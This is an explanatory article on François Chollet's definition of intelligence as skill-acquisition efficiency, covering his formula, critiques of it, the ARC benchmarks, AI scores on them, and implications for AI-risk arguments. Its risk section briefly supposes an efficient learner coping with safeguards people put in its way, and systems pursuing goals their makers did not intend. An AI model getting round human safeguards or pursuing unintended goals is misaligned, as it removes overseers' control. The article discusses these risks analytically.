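# Skill-acquisition efficiency as a definition of intelligence, and what it implies for claims about AI risk

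## What is skill-acquisition efficiency, and why does it matter for claims about AI risk?

Skill-acquisition efficiency is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed that AI researchers use the word "intelligence" for this efficiency rather than for skill itself. His proposal matters for warnings that AI could become dangerous or uncontrollable, because many of those warnings are about machines more intelligent than people.

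Suppose two systems play a video game equally well, but one has practised for an hour and the other for thousands of years of simulated play. They would score the same on a test of playing strength, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided it did not start out knowing more about the game. In his view, if two systems begin with similar knowledge and get similar amounts of practice on tasks nobody told them about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

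The thousands of years come from the real case of OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, a strategy game between two teams of five. According to OpenAI, it played about 45,000 years of the game against itself over ten months. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. Chollet called the system very brittle because players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. He also noted that it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

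"Brittle" is a little strong for OpenAI's Dota 2 system. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the public could play against the system for four days, it won 7,215 of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 different teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, but the system still won about 99% of the rest.

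The charge of narrowness has better support. The system played only 17 of 117 characters, by the developers' own count, and hand-written rules decided which items it bought. When OpenAI tried a pool of 25 characters, the system played the new ones at roughly the level of the top 5% of players, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional standard before the match. One result is evidence against narrowness, because the system could play alongside humans without further training even though it had trained only with copies of itself as teammates.

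"Efficiency" in this definition means efficient use of information, not speed or low use of electricity or computing. Chollet mentions those other kinds of efficiency but sets them aside because he thinks information efficiency is the most useful for research. However, calendar time matters to someone who wants to know when a machine will have some skill, and OpenAI Five learned fairly quickly in calendar time even though it used information extraordinarily inefficiently.

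### Skill and learning as two views of intelligence

Chollet was arguing against the view, as old as the field of AI, that intelligence is a collection of skills. In 1968 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. On this view, a programmer could eventually reproduce all of intelligence by writing down enough rules and facts. Until the mid-1980s, many AI textbooks did not mention learning.

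The rival view is about as old. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine might learn as a child does, and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, wanted machines that could do tasks for which nobody had prepared them. Psychologists similarly distinguish crystallized intelligence, which is knowledge and skill already acquired, from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the psychologist H. Woodrow, who described intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and notes that people tend to call a child gifted for learning fast, not for knowing a lot. The basic idea therefore predates Chollet, and *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes him as following earlier authors. He added a measure that rates a learner lower the more prior knowledge and experience it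 needed to acquire a skill.

Skill is a good measure of intelligence in people, which is why it looked like a good measure for machines too. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using general abilities that would serve for many other things. We can't infer the same of a chess program. Chollet writes that when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers found that they had learned how to build a chess computer and very little about thinking. Deep Blue's play showed the intelligence of its engineers, and Chollet considers the program itself no more intelligent than the ink and paper that carry the proof of a theorem.

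Defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency invites the complaint that critics of AI move the goalposts. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a computer learned to do something clever, critics said it was not thinking. Chollet answers that people who make this complaint confuse the process of acquiring skills with the skills it produces. His reply is fair, but it only helps if someone also specifies in advance what a machine must do to count as intelligent. Chollet seems to have recognized this, since the same paper introduces a test, the ARC puzzles.

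### What the definition counts

Skill is how well a system performs a task at a given moment, however it gained that ability. A pocket calculator has great skill at long division.

Priors are the task-relevant information a system has before it starts to learn. A violinist who takes up the viola already has most of what she needs, so her progress in the first month is weak evidence of how fast she learns. People are born with priors too. Infants expect objects to go on existing and have some sense of small numbers. Chollet wants a test to correct for priors, except for the brain's built-in strategies for learning, which are what he is trying to measure.

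Experience is the new, task-relevant information that a system receives while it learns, not the hours it spends practicing. If two pupils do the same hundred exercises and one understands the method after ten, the remaining ninety teach her nothing and do not count as experience. The second pupil needs all hundred to understand the method, so they all count.

A developer can use both priors and experience to "buy" skill, in Chollet's phrase. His example is a large table that stores a good response for each of many situations in a video game and, in a new situation, uses the entry for the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table could play any video game well. It would have learned everything it does from data, so learning from data doesn't prove intelligence either.

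Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and it comes in degrees. A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible position doesn't need to generalize, because no position is new to it. An image classifier trained on thousands of cats and dogs can sort new pictures of cats and dogs, but nothing else. A robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would generalize much more broadly, and people can go further, handling tasks that have only an abstract similarity to anything they have done before. Chollet adds the condition that the situation should also be new to the system's developers. Otherwise an engineer can work out how to solve a type of IQ question and write the solution into a program, and the program's score then reflects the engineer's ability.

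The scope of an intelligence measure is the set of tasks it covers, along with the value placed on each. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A very fit person can run, climb and swim, but no amount of fitness would help them on the surface of Venus. He thinks human intelligence is general in the same limited way. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a very crude rule of thumb. Chollet therefore treats "general intelligence" as a matter of degree over a stated range of tasks, and for AI he proposes the range that humans can handle.

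In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, from June 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet what good intelligence is if developers can brute-force everything that supposedly requires it. Chollet replied that intelligence would be useless in an unchanging world. Many insects get by on behaviour written into their genes, but people need intelligence because the world keeps changing. For the same reason, he expected a self-driving car from California to fail if someone moved it to London. But he also granted that memorization could automate almost anything that stays the same, potentially including many jobs. Much of the disagreement about risk depends on that concession.

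### The bearing on AI risk

Many warnings about AI concern superintelligence, an idea familiar since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophy paper, describes a superintelligence as a system that exceeds human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest. Critics object that "intelligence" has no measurable meaning when used this way. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that predictions of AI doom rest on intuitions about a word with no technical definition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and prefer to speak of capability and power.

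Chollet's definition makes intelligence something that could in principle be measured. A machine would be more intelligent than humans if it reached the same level of skill, over the same range of tasks, with less prior knowledge and practice. He sees no reason in principle why machines could not do this. A reader can then take a particular warning about AI, replace "more intelligent than humans" with "more efficient at learning than humans", and see whether the argument still works.

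However, Chollet wrote the definition to point research towards more flexible systems, not for that purpose. He says that many definitions may be valid, that his is not the "one true" definition, and that he does not expect broad agreement on it. One of the two speakers in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likes the definition very much but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. So showing that today's systems fall short of intelligence in Chollet's sense is not enough to show that AI is safe. That would also take an argument that danger depends on learning efficiency, and there are four main positions on whether it does.

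The definition weakens warnings about AI risk if systems improve mainly by absorbing more data. Such systems gain skill without gaining intelligence, so their progress is poor evidence that superintelligence is near or that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, a forum post about Patel's interview, is a typical example of this reasoning. Its author doubts that human-level AI is close, and therefore also doubts that extinction risk from AI is overwhelmingly important.

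**One view is that warnings about AI risk don't depend on the concept of intelligence, so redefining it doesn't affect them.** On this view, the warnings depend on capability, meaning what a system can bring about with its skills, speed, number of copies, tools and access. *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), a reply to an earlier essay by Chollet, expresses concern about technology whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, but calls the focus on "intelligence" unappealing. Chollet's own paper partly supports this view, since he accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when only the task matters. For example, a company that fears a break-in wants to know whether a system can break in, and has little reason to care how many examples the system needed to learn how.

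**AI would be more dangerous if it had the skill-acquisition efficiency it now lacks.** An efficient learner could cope with obstacles and opponents it had never met in training, including safeguards people put in its way. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions whether AI should still be called "normal" technology once it matches humans in generalization, data efficiency and fluid intelligence. A commenter in the forum discussion *LLMs won't lead to AGI* points out that people argued for work on extinction risk from AI long before today's language models existed, so a weakness in those models does not by itself answer their arguments. This position is compatible with the previous one, since inefficient learners may already be dangerous and efficient ones may be more so.

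**Learning efficiency is too poorly measured to settle questions about AI risk.** Chollet says fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors. He also says a good test needs statistical evidence of how well success on it predicts success at real-world tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the ARC puzzles measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle and not general intelligence. If so, ARC scores, high or low, are weak evidence of how dangerous a system is.

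## How does the formal definition work?

In section II.2 of his paper, Chollet turns his definition into a formula. For each task, the formula compares how much a system had to work out for itself with how much information it started with or received during practice. The score is higher when the system had to work out more from less information. To quantify both, Chollet uses a branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of computer programs.

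### The task, the learner and the skill program

Chollet models learning as an exchange between a task and an "intelligent system", his term for anything that does the learning, however poorly.

A task presents situations and scores the responses. In chess, a situation is a position on the board and a response is a move. The task also returns feedback, which can be complete, partial, late or missing. A chess player often finds out only many moves later whether a move was good.

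The intelligent system writes a separate program, which Chollet calls a skill program, to take in situations and respond to them. If the intelligent system is an algorithm for training neural networks to play games, the skill program is the trained network. A skill program can have a working memory, so it can handle a series of connected situations without going back to the system that made it.

In each round of the training phase, the task produces a situation and the system writes a skill program without seeing it. The program responds to the situation, the task returns a score and feedback, and the system updates itself before the next round. Chollet calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum.

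When training stops, the intelligent system writes one last skill program. In the evaluation phase, that program handles a new series of situations without the system's help, and its average score is the skill the system has reached.

### Measuring information by program length

Chollet counts only task-relevant information as priors or experience, so he uses algorithmic complexity to measure how much a system knows about a given task.

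The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. The program runs on a fixed universal computer, an idealized machine that can run any program. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest program has to contain the results themselves.

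The relative complexity H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when given b as input. If b is a long novel and a is the same novel with its chapters in reverse order, both have high complexity, but H(a | b) is tiny because the program only needs to reorder the chapters.

Programs are strings too, so the same measure shows how much one program helps in writing another. Chollet applies it to the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the evaluation, or Sol for short. Generalization difficulty, priors and experience are all fractions of Sol's complexity.

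**Generalization difficulty.** Let TrainSol be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Generalization difficulty is the share of Sol that someone would still have to write if they already had TrainSol:

$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol)}{H(Sol)}$$

Generalization difficulty (GD) is 0 if the simplest behaviour that works in training also works in the evaluation, and close to 1 if that behaviour doesn't help there at all.

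The simplest rule that fits the evidence can generalize worse than a longer one, though people usually expect it to generalize best. Chollet gives a small example in which a learner has to label points on a line as true or false. In training it sees −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if greater than zero", but this rule mislabels the evaluation point −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. In Chollet's view, the shortest training program leaves out all information that training did not require, including information that would have helped later.

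If −0.1 had been labeled false, though, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. A task's generalization difficulty therefore depends on what the evaluation requires as well as on the training data.

In the final formula, Chollet uses a stricter version that also supplies the system's initial state, IS₀, as free input:

$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol,\ IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

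This accounts for cases where an engineer works out the solution and writes it into the system in advance. Sol is then easy to produce from the initial state, so GD falls towards 0.

**Priors.** Priors are the share of Sol that the initial system already supplies:

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

A system could hold an entire encyclopaedia and still have priors near 0 for a task on which the encyclopaedia has no bearing.

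**Experience.** In each round of training, the system receives some data. Chollet takes the length of program needed to get from the system's current state to Sol, and subtracts the length needed when those data are available as well. The difference is what the data added. He sums it over all rounds and divides by the complexity of Sol:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \left[ H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t,\ data_t) \right]$$

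Here ISₜ is the system as it is in round t. The sum depends on what information the system has at that moment, so repeated information counts again if the system has lost it.

### The formula

With these parts, the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is:

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \cdot \theta_T \cdot \sum_C \Pr(C) \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

For each task T, ω is the task's value and θ is the skill level the system has to reach. The formula sums over the curricula C that bring the system to that level, weighting each by its probability so that one lucky curriculum does not decide the result. It then averages over all the tasks in the scope. In Chollet's second version, θ is the highest skill the system can reach instead of a level fixed in advance.

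The fraction's numerator raises the score of systems that cope with situations unlike the ones they trained on, and its denominator lowers the score for built-in knowledge and practice. A task with no generalization difficulty adds nothing to the score, however quickly the system learned it. The value and the skill level scale the result, so learning something worthless very efficiently, or something valuable badly, adds little.

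All three quantities in the fraction are divided by H(Sol), so it cancels, leaving a ratio of two amounts of information. The numerator is the information still missing after the initial system and the simplest training solution have contributed all they can. The denominator is the information the system had at the start plus what it gained in training.

Suppose three systems reach the same skill at the same task, where value and skill both equal 1 and the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured such quantities for a real system.

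The *quick learner* starts with 200 bits of the solution and gains 300 in training. Its training was so short that the simplest program fitting it is far from one that solves the evaluation, and 500 bits are missing. The *slow learner* also starts with 200 bits but gains 800 in training. After that much practice, little in the evaluation is new to it, and only 100 bits are missing. The *preloaded system* starts with 900 bits because its developers built in most of the solution. It gains 50 more in training, and 50 are missing.

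| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalization difficulty (GD) | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Preloaded system | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |

All three would score the same on a test of skill, but under Chollet's formula, the quick learner scores ten times as high as the slow learner and about nineteen times as high as the preloaded system.

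The quick learner could solve the task with information about only half of the shortest solution because it doesn't have to find that solution. Many different programs may reach the required skill, and P and E measure only information about the shortest of them.

The preloaded system could not have scored much higher, whatever it did. Extra input never makes a program harder to write, apart from a few symbols telling it to ignore the input. So H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) can't be larger than H(Sol | IS₀), give or take a small constant. Dividing both by H(Sol) gives:

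$$GD \leq 1 - P \quad \text{(up to a small constant)}$$

With priors of 0.9, generalization difficulty is at most 0.1. Even if the preloaded system needed no practice, its score could not exceed 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 0.11. With priors of 0.99, the maximum score is about 0.01, and a system that starts with the whole answer scores roughly zero. Priors therefore lower a system's score in two ways, by raising the denominator and limiting the numerator.

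That result is right for a pocket calculator, but less satisfactory for a system that knows a great deal and might also be an excellent learner. If every task in the scope is familiar to such a system, it scores near zero even if it learns well. A low score can therefore mean either that a system learns badly or that the tasks required no learning. This is a good reason to test systems on unfamiliar tasks, and to be cautious when someone cites a low score as evidence that a very knowledgeable AI system is safe.

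### Finished programs have no intelligence

In Chollet's scheme, intelligence belongs to the system that writes skill programs. The finished program has skill but no intelligence, because the learning that produced it is over. If a company trains a system, freezes it and sells copies, the copies have no intelligence in this sense, even if they are highly skilled and can cause harm.

However, whether a system counts as a finished program depends on how the task is defined. A typical language model's internal settings stop changing when its training ends. If the task is "answer whatever users type", the frozen model is a skill program. But suppose the task is a single puzzle, and the user's message contains a few solved examples. The model reads them, works out a rule and writes a short program that applies the rule to new cases. Chollet says a system that looks at an ARC puzzle and writes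 a program to solve it is an intelligent system. So the same frozen model has no intelligence if the task is answering users, but may have some if the task is the puzzle. Anyone who says a model on the market has no intelligence in Chollet's sense needs to specify the task.

### Computation, time and energy are missing

Because the formula counts only information, a system that needs a year to learn a task can score the same as one that needs a second. In section II.2.2, Chollet lists penalties that other researchers might add for the computation the learner uses, the computation the finished skill program uses, the time it takes to produce a skill program, the energy spent, and risk. By risk he means danger to the learner itself, such as an animal faces when it explores unfamiliar ground, not danger to others.

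The missing terms can hide very large differences. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. The survey counts this as support for Chollet's idea of intelligence, but the figure seems to measure the wrong thing. It comes from an analysis of cost against performance, and cost does not appear in his formula. Two systems with the same priors and the same examples have the same skill-acquisition efficiency even if one spends a thousand times as much as the other on the same puzzle.

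In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) propose viability-corrected skill acquisition, a measure for living things and machines, to account for resources that the formal definition leaves out. It divides the improvement in a system's performance by a weighted sum of the data, energy, time and development required. Improvement counts only while the system keeps itself in working order, because they don't think an organism that learns fast by destroying itself is intelligent in the biological sense. Each resource is expressed as a multiple of a baseline that the researchers fix in advance, since joules and hours can't be added directly.

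For example, suppose that two systems improve equally and all four costs have equal weight. The first system matches the baseline on every cost. The second does too, except that it uses nine times the baseline energy. The average cost is 1 for the first system and 3 for the second, so the second scores a third as high. Under Chollet's formula, this difference in energy would not affect their scores.

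The new measure also has weaknesses. Its weights are a matter of choice, so López-Díaz and Gershenson want researchers to publish the separate costs along with the score. They also describe the programme as preliminary. They present the measure as an extension of Chollet's, but it has no separate term for priors or generalization difficulty. A system could therefore score well because its designers built in most of the answer, unless the development cost included their work.

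The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, took a simpler approach in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test in which players work out unfamiliar games without instructions. The foundation counts the moves a player makes and treats this one number as covering data, time, computation and risk. Moves are a reasonable stand-in for data and risk, since each move reveals something about the game and may lead to a loss, but a poor one for computation, because the foundation does not count reasoning steps, tool calls or retries inside the model. A system could therefore reason for an hour before every move without lowering its score.

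The score doesn't count the time or computing power a system uses to learn, so it can mislead about danger in either direction. A system that learns from very few examples but needs a month and a warehouse of computers may be less dangerous than its score suggests, while one that needs many examples but learns quickly on little hardware may be more dangerous.

### The goal is an assumption

Chollet assumes that the intelligent system is trying to write skill programs that score well, and he doesn't try to explain why it would. The scoring rule is part of the task. His formula therefore describes how efficiently a system learns when it is trying to learn, but not what it would try to do if nobody gave it a task.

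*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* requires a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to state whether a system must set its own goals, must not, or may do so to some degree. Any of these answers is acceptable, but without one a judge can't tell whether a system that only acts when prompted should qualify. Chollet's formula falls short of this standard because it doesn't give an answer, though he designed it to guide research rather than to settle who has built AGI.

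The ARC Prize Foundation includes goal-setting among the abilities that *ARC-AGI-3* tests. Players have to work out the objective of each game for themselves. This is harder than following an instruction, but very different from choosing one's own aims, because the game's designers chose the objective. A system could be very good at guessing what a designer wanted without having any aims of its own.

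Many warnings about AI are about systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. A system's score on Chollet's formula would not show whether it has such goals, so anyone who argues from learning efficiency to that kind of danger needs a separate argument about goals.

### Can anyone calculate the score?

No algorithm can calculate H(s) for every string. If one could, a program much shorter than a billion bits could use it to search through all strings and print the first one with a complexity of more than a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because no program that short can print a string that complex.

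In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Yuri Gurevich points out that approximation doesn't solve the problem either, because no computable function stays within a fixed distance of H(s) for all strings, however large the distance. Ordinary file compression gives an upper limit on H(s), because the compressed file and the program that unpacks it together form one way to print the string. But nobody can know in general how far below that limit the true value lies.

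Gurevich's second technical complaint, in some ways a worse one, is that the value of H(s) depends on the programming language. Mathematicians usually accept this because switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but the constant can be enormous, and Chollet's quantities are ratios. Gurevich imagines a task for which the numerator of GD is 1 and the denominator is 100, so that GD, which ranges from 0 to 1, is 0.01. In another language, where both lengths are greater by a million, GD for the same task is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1.

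The same change would alter the ranking of the three systems above. If every program in the new language had to begin with a meaningless preamble of a million bits, the amounts of information that priors and experience supply would stay the same, because each is a difference between two lengths, but the amount still missing would grow by a million bits. The quick learner's score would become 2,001, the slow learner's about 1,000 and the preloaded system's about 1,053. The preloaded system would then rank above the slow learner, although neither system has changed.

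Nobody would choose such a language. The student in Gurevich's dialogue suggests picking one language with as little built-in information as possible and keeping to it. Gurevich grants that this would work in principle, but H(s) would still be uncomputable. He concludes that Chollet's approach does not really depend on this mathematics. Chollet proves no theorems with it, and Gurevich thinks the mathematics can serve as motivation and inspiration, as it usually does elsewhere.

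The formula seems best read as an account of what a fair comparison would have to control for and whether each factor should raise or lower the score. It can't produce a number for a real system, so any figure offered as a system's intelligence in Chollet's sense must come from a substitute measure.

A researcher can build a substitute by narrowing the tasks. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses a family of artificial worlds, each governed by a combination of rules. The experimenters hold some rules back from training and set the difficulty by choosing how many and which ones, so they can measure generalization directly. Narrowing the tasks also limits how broad that generalization can be. According to the paper, most of its levels test only new cases of a familiar kind, and the hardest level is a small step towards the broad generalization that interests Chollet.

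### Who chooses the tasks and their value?

Whoever applies the formula chooses the scope and the values ω, and these choices can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 1.0 on puzzles and 0.1 on negotiation, while another scores 0.4 on both. If both tasks have a value of 1, the puzzle specialist ranks higher, by 0.55 to 0.4. If the value of negotiation is raised to 3, the all-rounder ranks higher, by 0.8 to 0.65.

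Chollet openly calls the value of a task subjective and argues that every measure of intelligence has a scope, whether or not its inventor admits it. Not everyone accepts his choice of humans as the reference point for AI. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* cites a 2026 proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues to measure skill acquisition without that reference point.

In practice, the larger worry is that someone will choose the tasks after seeing the results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a single score can hide the value judgments behind it, and that people tend to trust the number more than they would the judgments themselves. It recommends fixing the range of tasks before anyone tests a system, and disclosing any later change. This would not make the choice objective, but it would stop a developer from picking the tasks on which its own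 system does well.

The required level of skill, θ, is another such choice. Joseph Chen, in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes a student who learns very fast until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slows down, and a classmate who starts slowly but is faster over the last stretch. He asks which is more intelligent, and objects that learning efficiency only makes sense if people learn at a constant rate. The objection doesn't apply to Chollet's formula, which adds up experience round by round and needs no constant rate. But Chen's example shows that the answer can depend on θ. The first student may count as more intelligent if θ is 80%, and her classmate if it is 99%.

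### Is this what people mean by intelligence?

Gurevich accepts that learning a skill efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but he doubts, for reasons unrelated to the mathematics, that intelligence reduces to learning efficiency. He reports that other people ask whether the definition accounts for creativity or emotional intelligence.

Chen offers two counterexamples to the definition. Studies find that children learn better than adults, so the definition seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. It also seems to imply that some AI systems are already far more intelligent than people, because they can memorize hundreds of thousands of items in a short time.

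The AI memorization example fails because learning quickly is not the same as using information efficiently. If the hundreds of thousands of items bear on the task, they count as a great deal of experience, which lowers the score. The example of children is harder to dismiss. Adults usually bring more priors to a task, and a fair comparison would have to correct for them, which a simple finding that children learn better does not do. If children still scored higher after the correction, Chollet would have to accept that his definition departs from ordinary usage. That would not necessarily defeat the definition. Chen judges definitions by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who allowed a scientific definition to differ considerably from the everyday concept if it was useful enough.

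The definition's usefulness depends on what it describes. Gurevich put Chollet's definition to Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who has proposed a rival concept called educability. Valiant said that Chollet has a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. He thought it would be hard for any model to match the everyday idea of intelligence, and that the challenge was to say what important thing the model does capture.

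Chollet could answer that the formula captures a real difference between fast and slow learners, but it can't establish that this difference is a single general ability. A system might learn puzzles from very little information but need enormous amounts to learn how to negotiate, and averaging over the scope would still give it a single score. Only tests on many different kinds of task could show whether efficiency at one predicts efficiency at the others.

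## How do the ARC tests measure it, and how have AI systems scored?

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system, but he also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its puzzles require little prior knowledge and come with only a few examples. This keeps priors and experience roughly equal across test-takers, so differences in score should come mainly from what each can work out for itself. Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, alongside his 2019 paper. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

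### The puzzles of ARC-AGI-1

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every square correct.

Suppose the first grid in each pair has several green outlines on a black background, and in the second grid some of the outlines are filled with yellow. Someone who compares the pairs will notice that the closed outlines are filled, while those with a gap stay black inside. The test-taker then applies this rule to a new grid, where the outlines have different sizes and shapes.

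The design follows the definition closely. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the foundation keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores secret, so they should be new to both the system and its developers, as Chollet requires. Each puzzle also limits experience by giving only a few examples, so a system that needs thousands to learn a rule will fail, even if it would do well with that many.

To control for priors, the puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from very early in life. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things act in pursuit of goals, that small collections can be counted and compared, and that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another. The puzzles contain no words or culture-specific symbols, so someone who has never been to school could solve the puzzle with the green outlines.

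However, the score is only the share of puzzles solved. A system that works out the rule after one example gets the same credit as a system that needs all of them. Knowledge that developers build in doesn't lower the score either. The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. Chollet would count those operations as priors, but they did not lower the winner's score.

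The best entry in the 2024 contest scored 53.5% using test-time training, which adjusts a neural network's internal settings on each new puzzle before it answers. Commercial language models had made little progress until then, even though developers kept training larger models on more text. They first made substantial progress in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. Models that answer directly still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% when ARC Prize tested it in July 2026.

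### Harder rules in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids and made the rules harder to find. A puzzle may require several steps of reasoning, several rules applied in the right order, or treating a shape as a symbol for something else. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. When it announced the test, ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without step-by-step reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits.

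Scores rose quickly after that. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest reached 24%. Claude Opus 4.5 led the commercial models in December 2025 with 37.6%, at $2.20 a puzzle. ARC Prize also verified a score of 54%, at $30 a puzzle, for a system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers.

A year later, four contest teams passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won in 2024 or 2025. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen of the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet connection, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

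Scores from contest entries and commercial models are not directly comparable. Contestants build their systems specifically for ARC and run them offline under a strict computing limit. Commercial models are far larger and have many other uses, and the foundation tests them on a different set of secret puzzles.

Both kinds of system can exploit a weakness of the grid format. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, until the secret puzzles are no longer very new to the system. The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not, and designed the third test partly in response.

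### The games of ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to gather evidence by acting, whereas a grid puzzle gives the test-taker all the evidence at once. Each task is a small video game on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

Players are told which actions are available and that they should try to win, but not what the actions do or what counts as winning. They have to work out the rules by trying things, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates mechanical parts.

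Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. A player who presses keys at random should beat a level less than once in 10,000 tries, although the foundation allows exceptions for first levels. In one game, random play wins the first level about once in 355 tries.

To check that the games differ, the foundation compared the length of a single program that solves two games with the combined length of two programs that each solve one. If the single program was at least 50% shorter, the games probably had too much in common. This is a rough, practical counterpart to the relative complexity in Chollet's formula.

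Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The foundation uses 55 secret games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its contest. The secret games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

### How moves become a score

In ARC-AGI-3, the number of moves stands in for experience. For each level that a player finishes, the foundation divides the human number of moves, h, by the player's number, a, and squares the result. The score for one level can't exceed 115%:

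$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the human standard is 10 moves and an AI system takes 100, its score is (10/100)², or 1%. A system that takes 20 moves scores 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, which the foundation considers too generous for play that is half as efficient. (The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.)

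In practice, a commercial model that needed 100 moves would score nothing, because the foundation would stop it at 50. Testing one model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, which is true for a single level. But players have to finish each level to reach the next, so a model stopped on an early level never reaches the later ones, even if it would have played them well.

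Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a player who finishes k of a game's n levels, the game score is:

$$G = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \cdot S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so someone who finishes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%. The total score is the average of the scores for all games.

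These rules make low scores hard to interpret. With five levels per game, a model that matched the human standard on the first level of four of the 55 games and finished nothing else would score about 0.5% overall. A score below 1% therefore means that a model almost never got past the introductory level.

A model can score 100% without beating the human standard on every level. In a game with five levels, a model could score 115% on the first four and 70% on the last, which is the hardest. Its weighted average would be 100%, even though it needed about 20% more moves than the human standard on the last level.

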